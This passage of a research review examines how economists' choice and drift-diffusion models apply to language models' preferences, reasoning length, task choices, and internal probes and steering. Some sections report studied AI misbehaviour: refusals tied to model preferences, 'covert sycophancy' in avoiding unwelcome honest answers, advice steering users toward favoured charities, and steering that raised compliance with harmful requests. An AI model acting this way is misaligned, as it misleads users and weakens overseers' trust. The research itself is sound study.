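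Abels and colleagues state that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their finding about elicitation and games depends less on this separation than the individual weights do. In the last round, discounting and planning have no effect, and lapses or low precision would only make choices more random. Random contributions in the public goods game would leave the partner with a moderate payoff, but Muse and Qwen consistently kept most of the money.

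## Drift-diffusion models and deliberation time

Abels and colleagues could not fully separate preferences from errors, partly because they had only choices as data. Decision times are further evidence, since a slow choice suggests that the options are close in value or that the chooser is cautious. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to analyse choices and decision times together. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until there is enough to decide.

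### Evidence, boundaries and time

Suppose a chooser compares options A and B. The evidence x starts at 0, and over a short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence for A builds up, and is negative if the evidence favours B. The term dW is random noise, and s sets its size. The chooser picks A if x reaches a boundary at a, and B if x reaches −a. In models of preference, the drift is the difference in utility between the options. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which reviews such models for pedestrians and drivers, explains that the boundary represents caution.

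The choice probability follows from the fact that exp(−2vx/s²) stays the same on average throughout the decision. It equals 1 at the start, and x ends at either a or −a, so

P(A) exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − P(A)) exp(2av/s²) = 1

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The noise averages to zero, so the average final evidence is v times the mean decision time. It is also a(2P(A) − 1), which equals a tanh(av/s²). Therefore

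mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The first formula is the softmax rule with a precision of 2a/s², so a more cautious chooser has a higher precision. With s set to 1, the two formulas give:

| Boundary a | Drift v | Share choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

The first two choosers choose A with the same probability, although the first has twice the preference (v) and half the caution (a) of the second. Choices alone therefore determine only the product av. Dividing 2P(A) − 1 by the mean time gives the ratio v/a, which is 0.5 for the first chooser and 0.125 for the second. The product and the ratio together determine v and a.

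Choices and response times determine the drift v and the boundary a only relative to the noise s, because doubling all three would change neither choices nor times. Researchers usually set s to 1, as *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) does. The fitted values also depend on the unit of time. If time were measured in tokens and one language model wrote twice as many as another for the same deliberation, its fitted boundary would be 41% higher and its fitted drift 29% lower.

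Response times help most when preferences are strong. If a is 1, a chooser with a drift of 3 picks A 99.8% of the time, and one with a drift of 5 picks it almost always. A hundred choices would hardly distinguish the two, but their mean response times are 0.33 and 0.20. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this extra information to learn people's preferences faster. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times substantially reduced errors in finding a person's favourite option.

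Deliberation times can also help distinguish a preference from a habit. Suppose a chooser is indifferent but leans towards whichever option comes first, so its evidence starts at 0.46 instead of 0. With a boundary of 1, it picks the first option 73% of the time, as does the first chooser in the table, which has a real preference. But the indifferent chooser takes 0.62 on average to pick the first option and 1.24 to pick the second, while the one with a preference averages 0.92 for either.

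### What economists can infer from response times

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, worked out exactly which data fit the model, allowing the boundary to change during the decision. They set s to 1 and calculate the drift as

v = √(I/2T)

Here T is the mean decision time. I is the average of (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share choosing A among choices made at a given moment. The boundary at that moment is ln(p/(1 − p))/2v. For the first two choosers in the table, I is 0.46, and the formulas return the correct drifts of 0.5 and 0.25 and boundaries of 1 and 2. (The estimator for real samples later in the same paper omits the 2s, which would overstate both drifts and both boundaries by 41%.)

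If the data come from a drift-diffusion model, only one combination of drift and boundary could have produced them. To test whether they do, researchers have to check that this combination reproduces the whole distribution of decision times. Matching only the choice share and mean time is not enough, because some constant boundary will always fit those two numbers. With several pairs of options, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drift for A over C must equal the drift for A over B plus the drift for B over C.

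*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to avoid assuming a noise distribution. Without such an assumption, even a clear majority of choices isn't enough to establish which option has the higher utility. Suppose A seems better by 1 on 70% of occasions and B seems better by 3 on the other 30%. The chooser usually picks A, but B is better by 0.2 on average.

Response times can rule out this kind of lopsided noise if larger differences lead to faster choices. In the example, the rare choices of B would be the quick ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's utility is at least as high as B's if, at every time t,

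F_B(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) F_A(t)

Here p is the share choosing A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices that the chooser has made by time t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler condition, which is that by any time t the chooser must have picked A at least as often as B. When this condition holds, large differences in favour of A are at least as common as equally large differences in favour of B, so the average difference can't favour B. Data from a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary always meet the condition when A is the better option.

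If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options that the chooser never compared. Suppose someone picks Z over X 80% of the time. Dividing 20% by 80% gives a quarter, so the relevant response time is the one by which they have made a quarter of their Z choices. In choices made at that time, Z's advantage over X is exactly twice its average. If the corresponding time for Z over Y is shorter, Z's average advantage over Y is larger than its average advantage over X, so the person prefers X to Y.

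Both results assume that easier choices are faster. Many experiments support this assumption for people, but researchers would have to check it for language models. If a model wrote a longer justification whenever it picked B, its B choices would look slow, and it could pass the test for preferring A even if it preferred B.

### What could serve as time

A language model's deliberation time could be measured in at least three ways, by counting the layers of its network, the items it observes before answering, or the tokens it writes while reasoning.

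Layers are the least suitable measure of time for modelling when a decision stops. In a standard model, every token passes through all of them, so an easy choice takes as many layers as a hard one. A researcher could record the layer at which one option's probability passes some threshold, but would then have chosen the decision boundary themselves.

Counting observed items is closest to the original model, as long as the language model decides when to stop. In one experiment in *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models up to 20 letters, one per turn, and let them answer at any point which of two target letters was more common. The models answered early in only about 12% of games. In the other games, the experiment ended the observation period, so these data provide little evidence about where a boundary might be.

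Reasoning tokens are the most popular measure of deliberation time, mainly because reasoning length correlates with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of task in a study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight language models which of two events better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Across 160 stories, the correlations for the seven reasoning models were between 0.23 and 0.55 after controlling for problem length. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step.

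A single run gives a noisy measure of deliberation time. At a sampling temperature of 0, some models got stuck in loops of repetitive text. Averaging 25 runs at a temperature of 1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55.

These correlations show that many of the same problems are hard for people and language models. That would follow if harder problems had lower drift for both, but it doesn't establish that either accumulates evidence to a boundary. Averaging also removes information about how choices and times vary together when the same problem is repeated, which a drift-diffusion fit needs most.

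Results from repeated runs count against the simplest drift-diffusion model, in which the boundary and drift are constant and evidence starts at zero. Under that model, wrong answers take as long as right ones. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compares 100 answers to each question from reasoning models and finds that shorter answers are more likely to be correct. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports longer reasoning before wrong answers to maths problems, although its averages combine easy and hard problems. A boundary that falls over time could explain slow errors, because late decisions then rest on less evidence. Drift that varies between runs could also explain them, because runs with weak drift tend to be both slow and inaccurate.

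### Counting letters

In their main experiment, Xue and colleagues tested how language models combine evidence when the right method is known. The models saw sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one per turn, and had to wait until the end to say which of two target letters was more common. They answered either immediately or after reasoning. The researchers estimated how much a target letter at each position affected the final answer.

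A language model must weight every letter equally to count correctly, just as a basic drift-diffusion model weights all evidence equally. When the models answered directly, however, the last letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and the middle ones had almost none. Their accuracy was about chance on most versions of the task. After reasoning, they were more accurate and weighted the letters almost equally.

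A leak, which makes accumulated evidence fade, could explain the weights in direct answers. If evidence decays with a time constant of 10 turns, a letter seen 10 turns ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. Xue and colleagues warn that the same weights could come from a model that responds less strongly to early letters when they first appear. A leak alone also can't explain why the first letters had more influence than the middle ones.

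Reasoning solves the problem of uneven weights but makes it harder to use reasoning length as a measure of deliberation time. Reasoning length grew markedly with the number of letters in all seven models. It fell only slightly as the majority became clearer, and replacing a fifth of the letters with irrelevant ones hardly changed it.

This casts doubt on the assumption that the chooser stops once it has enough evidence. Suppose a model read through the letters and stopped as soon as one target was ahead by four. It would read about 16 letters on average if 52.5% of the letters were the more common target, and about 13 if 60% were. The size of the majority would have little effect on how much this model read, so its weak effect on the tested models' reasoning length doesn't rule out this kind of stopping rule. But this model would read almost the same number of letters from a sequence of 60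 as from one of 40. The tested models wrote more when there were more letters, as we would expect if they recount the whole list. The transcripts the researchers inspected mostly show them recounting.

Recounting everything is sensible when a task asks for a count, so the same models might still stop at a boundary when they choose between hotel rooms or gambles. The study also tested only fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token.

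### Writing on after the answer is settled

Even if a language model accumulates evidence, the length of its reasoning may partly reflect text written after the decision. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. Ignoring brief reversals, the answer stayed the same throughout in 99% of cases where the model had to select a tool, compared with 24% for numerical maths problems.

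Some text after the last change of answer is compatible with a drift-diffusion model, because the leading option still has to reach the boundary. With a constant boundary, the time after the evidence last crosses zero makes up 35% of the mean decision time if the more likely option is chosen 73% of the time, and 60% if it is chosen 99% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, between 36% and 65% of reasoning tokens came after the last change, depending on the task. So these figures alone are not evidence that the model was only explaining a decision it had already made.

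The tool choices are harder to reconcile with the drift-diffusion model. If the evidence starts so close to a boundary that the answer almost never changes, the decision should be quick, but Qwen3-4B still reasoned before answering. Datta and colleagues also trained a classifier on the language model's internal activity to predict when its answer had become final. Stopping the reasoning at that point cut about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

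Researchers who study people allow for time spent on things other than deciding, such as reading the question, and usually assume that this time is constant. Ignoring it can cause large errors. If the first chooser in the table spent an extra 2.78 units of time writing up each decision, its mean total time would be 3.70, the same as the second chooser's. A researcher who treated all of this as decision time would infer twice the chooser's actual caution and half its actual strength of preference. Subtracting a constant would correct the error in this example, but the amount that language models write after deciding probably varies from run to run.

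*Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that changing the first token of the reasoning also substantially changes how much text follows, even when the text in between stays the same. If different openings lead to different lengths but the same choices, fitted caution would partly measure writing style.

### Whether longer reasoning is rational

Some researchers interpret reasoning length as a sign of resource rationality, which means weighing the benefit of more thought against the resources it uses. A resource-rational chooser would set its boundary by this trade-off and think longer when more is at stake or when each step of thought uses few resources.

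*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models records of several on–off variables and an outcome, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model can check every pair against the records, or go through the records and eliminate pairs. As the number of variables grew, the models switched from checking to eliminating. They switched less for logical rules such as "exactly one of the two is on", where each record eliminates fewer pairs. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was longer for these rules, and when there were more variables or records.

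Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any training reward for saving computation. The change of strategy is consistent with this, but problem size explained only a small part of the change (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). The growth in length is weaker evidence, because a model that followed a fixed procedure regardless of how much computation it took would also write more when there were more cases. The researchers suggest that length could correspond to human response time, but acknowledge that it might instead reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate results.

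In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) used tasks in which a simple machine moves between states, and varied two kinds of difficulty, the number of steps and the number of possible states. Reasoning was longer on tasks with more steps, but not on tasks with more states. Like the letter counts, this suggests that reasoning length mostly reflects how many operations a task requires. To test for a trade-off, researchers would have to keep the problem the same and vary the stakes or the penalty for each token.

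### What a direct fit would need

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model directly to a language model's choices and deliberation times. The closest is *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). In its task, each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is different. Each red multiplies the odds favouring the pressed button over any other by 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.2.

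The fitted model adds up the logarithms of this evidence, with a memory parameter that can give more weight to early or late rounds. A softmax rule then converts the total into a final choice. More reasoning made the weights more equal and made final choices follow the evidence more closely. For all 38 players, which included language models, pooled human participants and an optimal player, the fitted model predicted held-out choices better than the player's overall choice frequencies did. The researchers also recovered known parameters from simulated data, although they could not estimate the memory parameter well for players who chose almost at random.

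This model accumulates evidence but has no decision boundary, because the experimenters set the number of rounds. It also doesn't predict reasoning length, which was a poor guide to how much reasoning helped. GPT-OSS-20B used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when deciding which button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. But across eight models, extra reasoning reduced losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor sampling by only 3.0.

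A direct fit would require many runs of each choice, with the options in both orders and a sampling temperature above zero. Runs that reach the token limit should count as lasting at least that long, not as finished decisions. Researchers should fit the drift-diffusion model both to the full length of the reasoning and to the length before the last change of answer, since neither measures exactly when the evidence reaches a boundary. If the two fits rank the language models' caution differently, the ranking depends on which length is used as the decision time.

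The parameters should also respond separately to different changes. Raising a language model's reasoning effort should raise its boundary without affecting its drift. For the first chooser in the table, doubling the boundary would raise the probability of choosing A from 73% to 88% and multiply the mean decision time by 3.3. If higher effort tripled the number of reasoning tokens but left the probability at 73%, the extra tokens would not be accumulating evidence as in a drift-diffusion process. Making one option more attractive should change only the drift.

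The fit would then have to pass the tests of Fudenberg and colleagues and predict choices and times for new pairs of options. An obvious rival uses a softmax rule to predict choices and a separate formula to predict length from the number of items in the prompt and the usual amount of text after a decision. The letter-counting results suggest that this rival would be hard to beat on tasks with long inputs. Parameter recovery should include simulated agents that keep writing for varying lengths of time after they decide. If the fit works only when timing stops at the decision, researchers could misread the text that follows as a sign of caution.

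## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in other settings

Suppose we fit utilities to a language model's choices between charities, and they rank a panda reserve above a museum. Checking the utilities against new choices between charities tests how well they summarise the model's choices. Checking them against how hard the model works for each charity in a different task tests how well they predict other behaviour. Checking them against the model's internal activity when it reads about the charities tests how well they describe something inside the model.

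### Prizes for good writing

Before offering prizes for good writing, Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities for each of their seven models on each of four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. In all 28 fits, the utilities correctly predicted at least 89% of held-out choices. As one would expect, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility.

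Each model was then told that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry was selected as the best. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The tasks were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing which outcomes they would fund.

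With 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and kind of outcome, there were 8,400 pairs in total. The judges' combined verdict was a tie in 54% of them, and the win rates leave these out. The researchers ran several controls with the same tasks and judges:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
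| Urging the model to try hard against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a high-ranked prize improved it in none. The results don't rule out a small average effect from the prize, of up to 3.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 26.8 for urging.

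### Other explanations for the null result

If the models were already doing their best, no prize could have improved their work, and this does seem to happen on standard tests. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a companion post on the same experiments, reports that strong urging did not raise scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the researchers chose writing tasks where it did. Urging easily beat a version of the prompt in which the prize was a healthcare project at a children's hospital. The high-ranked prizes won only 48.6% of comparisons with that same version, so the models had room to improve.

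The models may not have believed the prize was real. A reader of the post raised this objection, and the reply was that harmful prizes did change the work and that the models' written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. The written reasoning is useful evidence, although the models could have suspected a test without writing it down. The effect of the harmful prizes is weaker evidence. One prize would have funded research into biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, and training could have taught a model to respond badly to such text whether or not it believed the prize was real.

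Even a model that believed the prize was real might not expect extra effort to win it. The expected benefit of trying harder is the increase in the probability of winning times the utility of the prize. The average utility gap between the paired prizes was 2.18, so if a model thought that more effort would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, the better prize would add only 0.02 to the benefit of trying. The experiment did not measure how much models expected effort to help, so it can't fully distinguish a preference that doesn't motivate effort from an incentive that seems too weak. Promising to save one more panda for every point in the judges' score would make the incentive clearer.

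Larger utility gaps did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, except possibly at the extreme. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the entry for the better prize won 57.3% of the time. The post attributes this to worse work for policies the models ranked very low, rather than better work for policies they ranked high. Together with the results for harmful prizes, this suggests that some low-ranked outcomes can discourage a model even though high-ranked ones don't encourage it.

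Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost. They also had no human comparison, so we don't know whether people would write a better essay about bicycle lanes to save pandas than to save cockroaches.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences predict some other behaviour much better than they predict writing quality. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five language models rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to give money to. The rank correlation between their preferences and their advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

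The advice prompt differs little from the original question. A model that judged one charity to do more good would choose it under either wording, even with no desire to see it funded. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own ranking.

The researchers then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The largest increase was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, no model showed a significant effect, although Slama and colleagues note that this part of the study could have missed small effects.

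They suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may outweigh the models' preferences when a user needs a correct answer, or the preferences may be learned associations that affect rankings but not effort. The first explanation implies that preferences could matter more in models with weaker helpfulness training, so testing models at different stages of that training would help distinguish the two.

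The results on advice also limit what we can conclude about safety from the null result for writing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. But a model that steers thousands of users towards its favoured charities could cause harm without trying harder for those charities.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of these preference questions are hypothetical, because the model never experiences or produces the outcome it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models from ten developers to write A or B on the first line of their answer and then begin the task they had chosen.

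In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference, adjusted for answer length, was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers collected 180 questions from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To produce the leisure questions, they let models write on any topic, then generated questions that would prompt similar texts. The leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models.

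These preferences were strong. For most models, the fitted utilities implied that the model would choose a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite about 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The average effect implies that, with other features equal, a model would choose such a question only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. The experiment does not show that models answer these questions less honestly when they have no alternative.

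The leisure result may also have a simpler explanation. A language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The researchers told it to imitate the casual style of real users, but the models being tested could still have favoured something about its wording. Having a language model rewrite the human questions would test this.

The 20 models largely agreed in how they ranked ten categories of questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. In a third experiment, where the models chose between professional tasks, the median correlation across nine economic sectors was lower, at 0.53. They favoured technical and scientific work over real estate. When given free time to write, the models produced similar essays, 84% of which were contemplative. Their activities differed more when they had free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6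 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

*Utility Engineering* used hypothetical questions and found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. Wang and colleagues confirmed this finding. For professional tasks, however, the trend in cycles was no longer statistically significant after they excluded models with a strong position bias. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, with fitted odds of 257 to 1 in favour of whichever professional task came first.

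The study did not offer the same models the same pairs with and without the obligation to do the work, which would be the most direct comparison with hypothetical questions. Real consequences matter in economic experiments because people expect to bear them. A language model picks a letter before starting the work, so having to do the work may not affect its choice at all. If the obligation made no difference, the choices would be no better evidence of motivation than hypothetical ones. The researchers also stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens without telling the models, so the experiment shows which tasks the models chose to start, but not how well they would have finished them.

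### Stated and revealed values

A gap between two sets of preferences can also come from the answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking which of two values matters more. The revealed ranking came from the models' choices in moral dilemmas between two actions that each favour some values over others. These dilemmas are hypothetical, so "revealed" has a weaker meaning here than in Wang and colleagues' work.

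When the models had to choose one option in both settings, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models. The researchers then allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in the questions about values, and left these answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, and it also rose for many other models. Forcing a choice between values that a model hardly distinguishes probably adds noise, including position bias, to the stated ranking.

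Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Many models gave so many neutral answers that few decisive ones remained for ranking the values, so the low correlation doesn't show that their stated values had no influence. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that was neutral about 90% of them would give 12 decisive answers, and connecting 16 values in one ranking takes at least 15.

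Leaving out neutral answers can also distort the sizes of the utility gaps. Suppose a model answers "equal" whenever the noisy difference in utility is between −1 and 1, and the true gap between A and B is 0.5. With the noise assumed by the softmax rule, it picks A 38% of the time, picks B 18% of the time and answers "equal" 44% of the time. If we keep only the decisive answers, the model picks A in 67% of them, which implies a gap of 0.73. A fit that also estimates the width of the neutral range would return 0.5. Answers of "depends" would need separate treatment, since a model may have strong preferences that differ from case to case.

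Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the two rankings more similar by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the rankings less similar, including in all the Claude models. A stated ranking therefore doesn't reliably guide these choices, even when it is in the model's instructions.

Other changes of setting can have similar effects. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured in short elicitation tasks did not carry over to games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most language models split money equally in simple allocation games, but favoured their own payoff more when the researchers hid the social context.

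### Predicting utilities from internal activity

Behaviour in a new setting depends on much besides utilities, so a failed prediction doesn't show that a model represents no preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for them inside two models with public weights, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it from the model's activity when it read that task alone:

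predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity at one layer, w gives a weight for each number, and b is a constant. On tasks left out of the probe's training, the correlation between predicted and fitted utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from the training, it was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

A probe could predict a model's choices without finding anything like a preference. If a model usually chooses maths, a probe that only detects maths will predict its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains how to tell this kind of descriptive probe from an evaluative one. When the context changes what the model prefers, a descriptive probe's predictions should fail, while an evaluative probe's predictions should change with the preferences.

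Gilg and colleagues changed the context by giving the models personas to play. When Gemma had no persona and acted as a helpful assistant, the probe gave lower scores to conversations where it fulfilled a harmful request than to similar harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to be a cruel character, the harmful conversations scored higher than the harmless ones. A comparison probe, trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, did not show this reversal. A smaller change, telling a model that it adored or hated cheese, also shifted the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, in close agreement with the model's choices.

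The reversal for the cruel character is limited evidence because it occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of a response. In Qwen, the difference shrank but kept its sign. The comparison probe's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the model was prompted to lie, so a description of the text can sometimes produce the same pattern. Changing Gemma's activity provides stronger evidence that it uses the information.

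### Steering the choices

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding a multiple of w to its activity on the words describing one task and subtracting it on the words describing the other. A change equal to 6% of the activity's average size raised the probability of choosing a task from about 1% when they steered against it to about 99% when they steered towards it. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing some of the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that decision.

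Qwen's probe predicted utilities even more accurately than Gemma's, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only about six percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. We therefore have evidence from both models that utilities can be read from their activity, but evidence from Gemma alone that this pattern of activity influences choices.

Even in Gemma, the pattern may not be a utility in the narrow sense. The same vector separates true statements from false ones, and adding it while the model wrote raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The vector could represent a more general approval or willingness. Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that steering may partly work by making one task more prominent. A stricter test would check whether raising the probe's score by one unit shifts choices as much as a fitted utility gap of one.

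The pattern is not necessary for Gemma's choices either. When the researchers removed it from the model's activity, Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, which is surprising and makes the test hard to interpret. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the model spreads the relevant information over many directions.

These results show, as behaviour alone could not, that Gemma's fitted utilities are more than a summary of its choices, since a pattern that predicts the utilities can also change the choices. But the main steering test used the same kind of choice as the fit, so it does not show that the utilities would predict effort. Researchers could combine the two approaches by applying such a probe to the prizes in the writing competition. If the probe's score were higher for high-ranked prizes, the model would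 have represented their value without writing any better. If it weren't, the competition might have failed to activate the preference.

### The model or the persona

The fitted utilities depend heavily on the persona. Gilg and colleagues refitted them for six characters, including a mathematician, a contrarian and the cruel character. The correlations with the default assistant's utilities ranged from about −0.15 to 0.45. By contrast, telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant hardly changed its preferences (correlation 0.975). A utility fitted without a persona therefore describes the model in its default role, not every agent built from the same weights.

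The personas do partly share an internal representation of utility. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but a probe trained only on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked under all six personas, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%.

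This sharing is only partial. Across the six personas, a probe's predictions for a new persona had an average correlation of 0.43 with that persona's utilities, but 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. The researchers found no clear evidence that one set of preferences underlies all the personas, because the remaining errors resembled the assistant's preferences no more than they resembled those of several other personas.

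Personas created by further training gave mixed results. In a small Llama model, the default model's probe predicted the preferences of trained characters better than the default utilities did. After the researchers trained Qwen to be sadistic, however, the correlation was −0.10 when the original model's probe was applied to the sadistic model and 0.05 when the sadistic model's probe was applied to the original. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate, although the experiments also differed in model family and training. A safety team monitoring a model with such a probe would need to recheck it after further training, because the old probe could return confident scores unrelated to the model's choices.
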